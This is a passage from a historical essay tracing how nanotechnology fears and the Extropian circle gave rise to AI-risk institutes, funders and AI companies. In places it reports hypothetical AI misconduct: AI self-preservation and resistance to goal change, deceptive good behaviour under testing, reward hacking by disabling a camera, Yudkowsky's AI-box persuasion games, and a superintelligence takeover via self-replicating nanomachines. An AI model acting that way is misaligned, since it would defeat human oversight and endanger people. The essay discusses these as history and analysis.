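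| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Respondents rated AI and nanotech weapons as the joint most likely causes of extinction. They thought nanotech weapons were much more likely than AI to kill a million people. For AI, their median estimate was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so they apparently expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. They put the extinction risk from a nanotech accident, a category that includes grey goo, at a tenth of the risk from nanotech weapons.

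These are weak estimates of the real danger. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered, and they left out blank replies, some of which may have meant zero. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" because of likely biases, and everyone who answered had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. But the survey is decent evidence of what this circle feared. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković also treated both technologies as major risks in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which they edited and published that month, listing "advanced nanotechnology" and "general artificial intelligence" next to each other.

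The tie did not last. LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, regularly surveyed its readers and asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. *2011 Survey Results* covers a round with 1,090 respondents. In the 2012 round, an engineered pandemic came first, while roughly one reader in seven chose unfriendly AI and fewer than one in twenty chose nanotechnology. These results exaggerate the change since 2008 because each reader could choose only one disaster, so someone who thought nanotechnology almost as dangerous as AI would have added nothing to nanotechnology's total. Many of the readers had also come to the forum for Yudkowsky's essays.

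Later assessments also showed more concern about AI than about nanotechnology. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* listed both among risks that could cause extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It put the chance of such an outcome in the next hundred years at 0.01 per cent for nanotechnology and 0 to 10 per cent for AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten, but gave no separate figure for nanotechnology.

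Bostrom still worried about nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015) was mostly about AI, but in it he named three dangers of nanotechnology: better computer hardware that would hasten AI, an arms race in nanotech weapons, and somebody deliberately releasing grey goo. He found the last two the most troubling, and thought that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk.

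### Could anybody build an assembler?

If scientists had shown that assemblers were impossible, that would be enough to explain the loss of interest. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, made the best-known attempt to show this. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

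Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed on 1 December 2003 with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes and ribosomes build things precisely without fingers, so the objection could not rule out every kind of molecular assembly.

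Smalley accepted the comparison and used it to make a better objection. He wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley argued, he should explain what it was, because chemists had not found it in centuries of looking. Smalley overstated enzymes' dependence on water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that some work in almost dry organic solvents, but it was still fair to ask what chemistry Drexler meant.

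Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. By his calculations, such a machine could carry out a million or more steps a second as reliably as a computer flips its switches. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "very, very short".

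Neither man had an experiment to settle this central question. Drexler's book contained calculations about machines that nobody could build. Smalley knew from his work as a chemist how reactions go wrong, but he had not worked out how short the list was or whether a short list might be enough.

Smalley was also concerned about the idea's effect on the public. He had read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. In the same exchange, Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. Drexler suspected Smalley of denying the danger to protect research funding, and protested that he himself had always cited the danger as a reason for more research.

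A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, could make simple materials and devices but probably not complex ones, because errors accumulate. If each part joins correctly 99.99 per cent of the time and a single mistake ruins the product, a device with 10,000 parts comes out right about 37 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts does so only about once in 22,000 attempts.

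Drexler's proposal was different because his machines would put the parts in place and could check for mistakes. The committee took neither side on it. It found no experiments from which anyone could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines could be, and it recommended doing some. It compared the theoretical work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which appeared 54 years before the first satellite. Drexler's supporters welcomed the recommendation in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The scientific record was therefore a good reason to expect assemblers later than Drexler had hoped, but it did not show that they were impossible.

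### How the word came to mean materials science

The American government had meanwhile started to spend heavily on different work that was also called nanotechnology. It set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies, and in 2005 eleven agencies reported spending a total of about $1.1 billion. In *The future of nanotechnology*, the physicist Richard Jones distinguished three kinds of nanotechnology. Incremental nanotechnology improves ordinary materials, as in stain-resistant trousers. Evolutionary nanotechnology makes small devices such as sensors. Only the third kind, radical nanotechnology, includes Drexler's machines, and almost all the federal money went to the other two.

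A writer in The New Atlantis (2004) thought that members of Congress believed they were funding molecular manufacturing, and would have been less excited by "stain-free nano-pants". If so, Drexler's vision helped to raise funds for a programme that excluded molecular manufacturing.

The exclusion of molecular manufacturing was partly deliberate. An early version of the 2003 law on nanotechnology research called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, so the 2006 committee began with that topic. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, explained that scientists had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. The law took effect two days after *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the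 letters.

Some of Drexler's concerns did get into the law. Congress asked for a study of responsible development and suggested that it might cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. In the summary of its report, the committee discussed the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials at some length but did not mention replicators or AI. This was partly because toxicologists can expose rats to particles that factories already make, while nobody could test a replicator. Researchers who wanted public money also had an obvious motive to keep their work separate from stories about the end of the world.

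Much the same happened in Britain. In 2003, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to newspaper headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo, as a member of the official working group recalled in Physics World. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Many participants at one of their workshops thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

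The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published their final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, in July 2004, a month after Drexler and Phoenix had argued that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators. Their working group saw no evidence that anybody would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and wanted regulators to concentrate on nanoparticles. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) summed up the conclusion as "No grey goo apocalypse likely, but still...". The group wanted British and European law to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, which would have to pass safety tests. It preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because the activities had only their tiny scale in common.

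These decisions explain why officials and the public stopped thinking about assemblers, but not why people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky turned to AI. Four years after the British report, the Oxford participants still gave nanotech weapons a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody.

### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Treder and Phoenix had founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002. The Foresight Institute both promoted the technology and prepared for it, while the center concentrated on the consequences, such as arms races and the collapse of whole industries when factories can copy themselves. Its founders expected molecular manufacturing by the early 2020s at the latest and thought governments had little time to prepare.

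The center was still active in November 2008. It and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies were among the sponsors of a meeting on global catastrophic risks in Mountain View, California, where Sandberg gave the opening talk, according to the institute. Treder then became the institute's managing director, and the center's public work seems to have dwindled around the end of the decade.

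The center had depended heavily on two people, and losing one of them must have weakened it. But Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was also small in 2008, so size alone cannot explain why one group faded and the other grew. A group that warns about AI can comment on each new system as it appears. The center had no working assembler to study, and no company was close to building one, so its timetable looked less plausible with each year that passed without news.

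### Progress in machines and in laboratories

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is about sixty times as long. METR later found an error that had inflated the recent values by up to 20 per cent, which hardly alters the comparison. The tasks are mostly in software, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

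Nobody can draw such a curve for assemblers. The most direct attempt to build an assembler was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist, traces the project's history and reports that the collaborators hoped to finish three of their four main steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

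The collaborators began with the task of placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Ordinary tools hold things by friction, but at this scale the tool has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. The brick may come away with the hand. In the collaborators' first simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two tools could also fuse if they touched. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked reliably in a better simulation, which titotal found surprising.

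Only one experimental team joined the project. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas in detail, agreed to try the work on real diamond. After ten months his team had only a few poor images of the surface, and they needed clear ones to tell whether they had placed an atom correctly. They changed to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and flipped a group of atoms back and forth by pushing it with a probe. titotal found hardly any mention of the diamond work after 2013. The Nanofactory Collaboration's web page *What is a Nanofactory?* still calls the machine "proposed".

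Other kinds of atomic control have improved. IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms in 1990. Physicists can now remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put phosphorus atoms in the gaps, and an Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, makes experimental quantum processors this way. Chemists have folded DNA into boxes and simple robots. But Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Kurzweil had predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to end poverty and disease by the 2020s.

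AI also turned out not to need assemblers, because ordinary chip factories supplied the hardware that Yudkowsky had expected from molecular manufacturing. A few thousand of Nvidia's 2020 graphics cards match the slowest nanocomputer that he thought sufficient in 2000, and AI companies now run far bigger installations.

Progress in AI best explains how large the gap has become, but it came too late to explain how the gap began. LessWrong's readers were already more concerned about AI than nanotechnology in 2012, when neural networks were only starting to win image recognition competitions. Reasoning from the previous decade probably mattered more at that stage. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought that a friendly superintelligence could deal with hostile nanomachines, but that better nanotechnology would do nothing to make an AI friendly. Anyone who accepted this had a reason to work on AI even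 if they thought the two dangers equally likely.

### Nanotechnology as a weapon for AI

Once people came to see AI as the larger danger, nanotechnology remained a concern as something a superintelligence might invent. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022) lists reasons to expect that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. In one passage, an AI designs proteins and persuades somebody to make them. The proteins assemble into a small factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves from common elements in the air. The bacteria spread on the wind, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. This order of construction, with proteins first and tougher machines later, follows the one Drexler described in 1986.

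Yudkowsky offered this example as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thought it would probably find something better. The lower bound is only useful if the example would work, and titotal attacked the example. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" had no matches in Google Scholar and seemed to have first appeared in a post by Yudkowsky in September 2021. Chemists normally use "diamondoid" for a particular family of hydrocarbons. Readers who looked the term up might reasonably conclude that he had made up the science as well as the term.

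The more serious objection is that nanofactories would take a long time to develop. At the current pace of research, titotal expected them to take at least sixty years, if they ever came. Even a clever AI would have to wait for experiments, because nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large structures. People have to order the parts, clean the samples and work out why earlier experiments failed, and an AI could replace them only with an automated laboratory, which would itself take years to build. *Grey goo is unlikely* adds physical difficulties, for example that a microscopic machine cannot keep one part hot and another cold, and that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of even real bacteria.

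Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, replied to titotal that this missed the point. He agreed that Drexler and the young Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to think that ordinary human science would produce assemblers in their lifetimes, but he was asking what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would consist of diamondoid. He argued that nobody in the nineteenth century could have explained how to build most twentieth-century inventions, but that a sensible person could have predicted many of them, including aircraft.

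titotal doubted that a million such minds would exist soon or would cooperate, and thought that even they would have to wait for experiments. Kokotajlo answered that people could act as their hands, and that with a whole obedient country to help them they might build an automated laboratory within a year. Both men admitted that they were guessing. Since then AI has become more useful at the first stage of Drexler's route. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. That makes the first step more plausible, but a protein that folds as intended is still a long way from a machine that builds with diamond.

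Yudkowsky broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply and said he now mostly wrote about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry about the missing methods for building with carbon. The new phrase covers far more materials but gives up some of what made diamond attractive. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that the great advantage of diamond-like machines was supposed to be their stiffness, which would let them place atoms exactly. Softer machines jiggle, make mistakes and need constant repair, much as living cells do, so they might not be far superior to ordinary germs.

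The argument for AI risk does not depend on molecular nanotechnology or any other particular weapon. A superintelligence that wanted to kill people could try an engineered virus, which requires no new kind of chemistry, or could turn existing weapons against their owners. titotal agreed, saying in the LessWrong discussion *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the essay examined one proposed method and did not claim to debunk AI risk as a whole.

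But having many possible methods of attack helps an AI less if the same obstacle could block them all. Suppose an AI has ten methods, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten need the same secret laboratory, and the AI has a 10 per cent chance of getting it, that probability cannot exceed 10 per cent. Slow experiments and the need for human helpers could also obstruct many methods at once.

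The other weapons would also be less effective than the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's story, which both killed everyone at once and gave the AI a way to make whatever it needed afterwards. An AI that used a virus would still depend on power stations, chip factories and mines, so it would need robots to run them before it killed the workers. Building those robots would take time, and people might notice. The reply therefore supports the claim that a hostile superintelligence could be deadly, but not the claim that it could strike without warning within days of appearing. That claim still depends on something close to Drexler's machines, or on a shortcut that nobody has described.

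## How did the concern reach research institutes, AI companies and funders?

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute grew out of a weekend meeting of nanotechnology enthusiasts. The Foresight Institute held the meeting, titled "Confronting Singularity", in Palo Alto on 19–21 May 2000 for about 200 people. The announcement, *Engines of Creation 2000*, listed AI on the agenda alongside nanoweapons, life extension, uploading, patent abuse and space expansion. Participants would meet in workshops of 10, 25 or 80 people instead of attending long lectures, and could add sessions on subjects they thought the organisers had missed.

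Yudkowsky, who was twenty, finished a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" the day before the meeting opened. He had "rushed out" the paper for the occasion, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At the meeting he talked with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organisation. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July, less than ten weeks later.

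Until 2006 the institute stated its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it was not yet a safety organisation in today's sense. In April 2001 Yudkowsky told Foresight's readers, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the institute's long-term plan was to bring about the singularity by building the first AI to surpass people. He also reminded them of a singularity group at that weekend's Foresight Gathering, so the two organisations still shared an audience a year later. Some of Foresight's members were working on AI too. Josh Hall had shown people at the Palo Alto meeting a draft of his paper "Ethics for Machines", and Drexler strongly recommended the finished version on Foresight's website.

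### From a mailing list to Oxford

In February 2000 Yudkowsky had started his own mailing list, SL4. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he devised to rank how strange a future someone could discuss calmly. People at the lower levels could cope with virtual reality or much longer lives, people at level three with nanotechnology and uploading, and people at level four with a superintelligence that changed everything. Members did not have to argue again about whether machines could think, but the disadvantage was that few of them would have objected that machines could not.

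Vinge had claimed that a superhuman prisoner would talk its way out of confinement, but some members of the list were sure that they would never let an AI out. To test this, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text conversation of at least two hours with a gatekeeper, who only had to keep refusing to release him. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002, and Carl Shulman in August 2005. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he then lost two games and stopped playing.

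He never published the conversations, so nobody else can tell whether he used a good argument, emotional pressure or a trick that worked only because it was a game. Three wins out of five against volunteers are weak evidence about machines, but they show that people who feel certain they could never be persuaded can be wrong. Shulman went on to work for the Singularity Institute and for Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

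Bostrom advised Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute before he had an institute of his own. Tyler Emerson, who became its executive director in 2004, recruited him and Christine Peterson of Foresight as advisers. In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with money from the technology writer James Martin. Anders Sandberg, his old correspondent from the Extropians list, soon joined the staff, and Robin Hanson became a research associate. At Oxford they could turn arguments from the list into academic papers that officials and other philosophers could cite.

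Drexler also came to the Oxford institute in the 2010s. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) was about AI, not assemblers. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than as one mind with its own plans. Billy Brown had made a similar proposal on the Extropians list in 1998, when he asked for tools that stop once they reach a goal.

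### The blogs and the Summits

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that his institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract them. He thought people could not learn to build a superintelligence by trial and error, so he wanted colleagues who were unusually good at noticing their own mistakes in advance.

Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky posted there almost every day on probability, human error, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. In 2009, Yudkowsky's posts became the founding material of LessWrong.

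People could now learn about AI risk without first becoming transhumanists. Luke Muehlhauser, for example, came across I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion before he knew what "transhumanism" or "the Singularity" meant, and thought it was probably correct. He became executive director of the Singularity Institute in 2011 and later moved to Open Philanthropy, by then one of the largest funders of work on AI risk.

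The institute also held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. The computer scientist Modha (2007) passed on the announcement of the second summit in *The Singularity Summit 2007*. The announcement listed 17 speakers over two days, including Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and Peterson and Neil Jacobstein from the nanotechnology circle. Researchers who would never have joined the Extropians list could speak at such an event without embarrassment.

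The organisations behind these events often shared staff. In *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, Socrates (2010) introduced Anissimov as the Singularity Institute's media director and a fundraising director of the Lifeboat Foundation. Anissimov had also consulted for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and one of Kurzweil's companies. Because of this overlap, warnings from four organisations in this period were not four independent judgements.

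### How DeepMind met its first investor

Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told TIME in 2023 that after reading it he had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent, and that he had not changed his mind. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland.

Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky also inspired Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, who credits a talk Yudkowsky gave. This is compatible with the influence of a book, which could have convinced Legg that AI was coming before the talk convinced him to work on it. Legg had other contacts in the circle, including his former employer, Ben Goertzel, who was active on SL4, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian affiliate,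 which gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered disease a close second.

In 2009 Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build AGI and needed an investor who would take the idea seriously. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an obvious candidate because he already supported the Singularity Institute. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he had matched other people's donations to it, up to $100,000. Together, the donations and his match came to $200,000, two-thirds of Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of the cost of three years of work.

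Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, and Thiel gave a party at his house. Hassabis had been "preparing for that meeting for a year", according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths, instead of describing the company. Thiel asked the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

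Hagey reports that Yudkowsky helped to connect DeepMind with Thiel, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same in 2023. The people involved therefore agree on the main facts, but they disagree about how much DeepMind's founders shared the Summit's outlook. Sebastian Mallaby writes in his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", as quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so the book is a good source for how Hassabis sees himself. But Hassabis has a reason to present himself as a pure scientist. On either view, he went to the Summit to seek money, and Legg already had ties to its organizers.

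The money from this meeting went to DeepMind, a company that intended to build AGI. The sum was more than twenty times what Thiel had put into the matching fund for the Singularity Institute, whose founder, Yudkowsky, had made the introduction. Yudkowsky had hoped that people who understood the danger would build AI first. Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, took the danger seriously and went on to lead a technical safety team there. But DeepMind's success also showed other rich people that building AGI was practical.

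Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. By then Thiel had stopped investing in it because he thought it had become too expensive and was too mainstream. His views later moved even further from Yudkowsky's. In a lecture reported in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he described a modern Antichrist who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

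### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He still held that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, however worthless. He now also argued that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, to stop people from changing its goal and to collect resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay switched on because it would make fewer if someone turned it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made this argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives".

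Bostrom added that a machine with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down. Good behaviour in tests would then prove little, as Billy Brown had told Hanson in 1998.

In a 2015 review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that Bostrom had made the problem look harder than it is. Davis reasoned that a superintelligence would know a great deal about people, so its designers could name some admirable people who are now dead and tell it to do nothing that most of those people would have seriously disapproved of. Legg similarly told TIME that later work had dealt with several difficulties that early researchers foresaw, including getting AI systems to understand human values. He put the chance of solving the problem by 2028 at 70 per cent.

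Today's language models support part of this. They usually interpret requests correctly, and nobody had to write out a definition of "human" for them. But a machine can correctly identify what its makers want without trying to do it, a point Bostrom had made about wicked people in his 1998 argument with Yudkowsky. Davis's instruction helps only if the designers can make the machine follow it.

Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book cannot have been the source of his worry, because he had tried to buy DeepMind early that year, before the book came out. According to a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis visited SpaceX in 2012. Musk described Mars as a refuge for humanity, and Hassabis answered that a superintelligence could follow people there.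 Musk then invested in DeepMind. If this account is right, Musk first took the danger seriously because of Hassabis, who was himself building the technology.

The book's effect on Altman is easier to document. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. In a second post he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser, who still ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. On 25 May he sent Musk an email that later became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that he doubted anybody could stop the development of AI, thought it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first, and proposed a kind of Manhattan Project. Altman, Musk and others announced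 OpenAI that December.

Altman's reasoning has the same form as Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, except that Altman feared losing the race to Google rather than to nanotechnologists.

OpenAI's founders also had more ordinary motives. Hagey reports that Altman and Thiel talked about DeepMind's progress before OpenAI began. According to Mallaby, Musk was bitter that DeepMind had rejected his bid. Hassabis was angry that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had sat through a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and then used what they heard against him. Altman sent his email before that meeting, so the meeting cannot have given him the idea, although it may have helped refine the plan.

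In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop. But the claim fits Altman's posts from 2015, and he had no need to share the credit.

### Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, found Yudkowsky's essays online in 2009 and arranged to meet him. He donated to the Singularity Institute and then spread the concern in person. In a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, he told the philosopher Huw Price that he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price described the ride in the *New York Times*. In 2012 Tallinn, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk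 at Cambridge. Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

Tallinn also bought shares in AI companies. He joined two of DeepMind's funding rounds after the first and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, worth at least $5 million at the price Google paid. He has said he invests in such companies partly to have a voice for safety inside them. The investment also helps a company build AI faster, and an outsider cannot easily measure which effect is larger.

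In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, posted a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and advised donors not to support the institute. He argued, among other things, that an AI could work as a tool that calculates an answer and shows it to people, without acting on its own. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy made it a main area of its giving. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists most of the later grants.

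| Year | From | To | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000 in matching money | Gift |
| About 2010 | Thiel | DeepMind | $2.25 million | Investment |
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Gift |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the renamed Singularity Institute | $3.75 million | Gift |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Gift |
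| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years | Gift |
| 2021 | Tallinn | Various organisations, many working on AI safety | $15–20 million | Gifts |
| 2021 | Tallinn and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Investment |

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI eight times as much as it gave Yudkowsky's institute, which had started the work but was no longer the main beneficiary. Some of the money was connected to the Extropians through digital currencies. Tallinn could give so much in 2021 because Ethereum had risen in price, and people who had grown rich on digital currencies also gave to Yudkowsky's institute in 2017. Some of the ideas behind these currencies came from three members of the Extropians list, Finney, Dai and Szabo.

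People at the funders and the companies also had close personal ties. On its page about the $30 million OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first investment round. At least two of the founders have said that books from this tradition affected them. Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he read Kurzweil as a student and that it helped interest him in AI. Benjamin Mann said on *Lenny's Podcast* in 2025 that the problem became real to him when he read *Superintelligence* in 2016. Both men were recalling events from many years earlier, and neither claimed that one book decided his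 career.

Some of the future founders had already tried to avoid examples like Bostrom's in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others published in 2016. They cited *Superintelligence* but thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make the discussion less precise. Instead, they described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or might switch off its own camera so that it could not see any mess. The second fault is a mild form of what Yudkowsky had called "wireheading" in *Creating Friendly AI*. An engineer could study it with the machines of 2016 without having a view on superintelligence.

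### What was dropped and what was kept

Organisations and writers concerned about AI began to drop futurist language, starting with the word "singularity". Around the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a business-education company that Kurzweil had co-founded. Soon afterwards it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and largely gave up public events in favour of mathematics. Bostrom avoided the word in *Superintelligence* because it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Amodei went further in an October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, objecting to "sci-fi" talk of uploaded minds and space exploration and preferring "powerful AI" even to "AGI".

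These institutes dropped cryonics from their programmes, though the people who ran them remained personally involved in it. In 2013 British newspapers reported that Bostrom and Sandberg had both signed up with Alcor. The institutes had no reason to mention cryonics, because research on how machines acquire goals doesn't depend on it. Mentioning it might also have led donors or officials to take them less seriously.

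The larger change was the move away from the Extropians' libertarian politics. By 2019 Open Philanthropy was paying for a centre in Washington to advise the American government on security and new technologies, and in 2024 Yudkowsky's institute set up a team to work on technical questions of regulation. Both moved in this direction because they feared a single irreversible mistake.

The central argument changed little. Good's machine that designs better machines, Bostrom's definition of existential risk and Yudkowsky's problem of giving an AI the right goals are all still in use. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) criticised these ideas from the left. He argued that writers had adopted Yudkowsky's 2001 division of superintelligence into friendly and hostile, which made the danger look like a technical failure. In his view, they then asked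 how to make an AI do what its programmer wants, but not whether the programmer's employer should want it.

He supported this with a thought experiment in which programmers have solved the technical problem, so every company's AI works as intended. Companies that keep more of their earnings can grow faster, so they gradually replace those that pay more to workers and owners. Suppose two companies of equal size each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One pays half of this to its owners and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other keeps everything and grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years the second is about ten times as large as the first. Pueyo concluded that even the rich might end up with nothing in an economy run entirely by such companies.

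The experiment assumes almost no legal limits on companies and does not explain why owners would keep tolerating a company that never paid them. It is still a fair criticism of much of the technical research, because the researchers who followed Yudkowsky mostly worked on the other problem. It is less fair to the older writers, since Stross's *Accelerando* and Bostrom's 2002 list both included a similar outcome.

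### The Foresight Institute changes its subject

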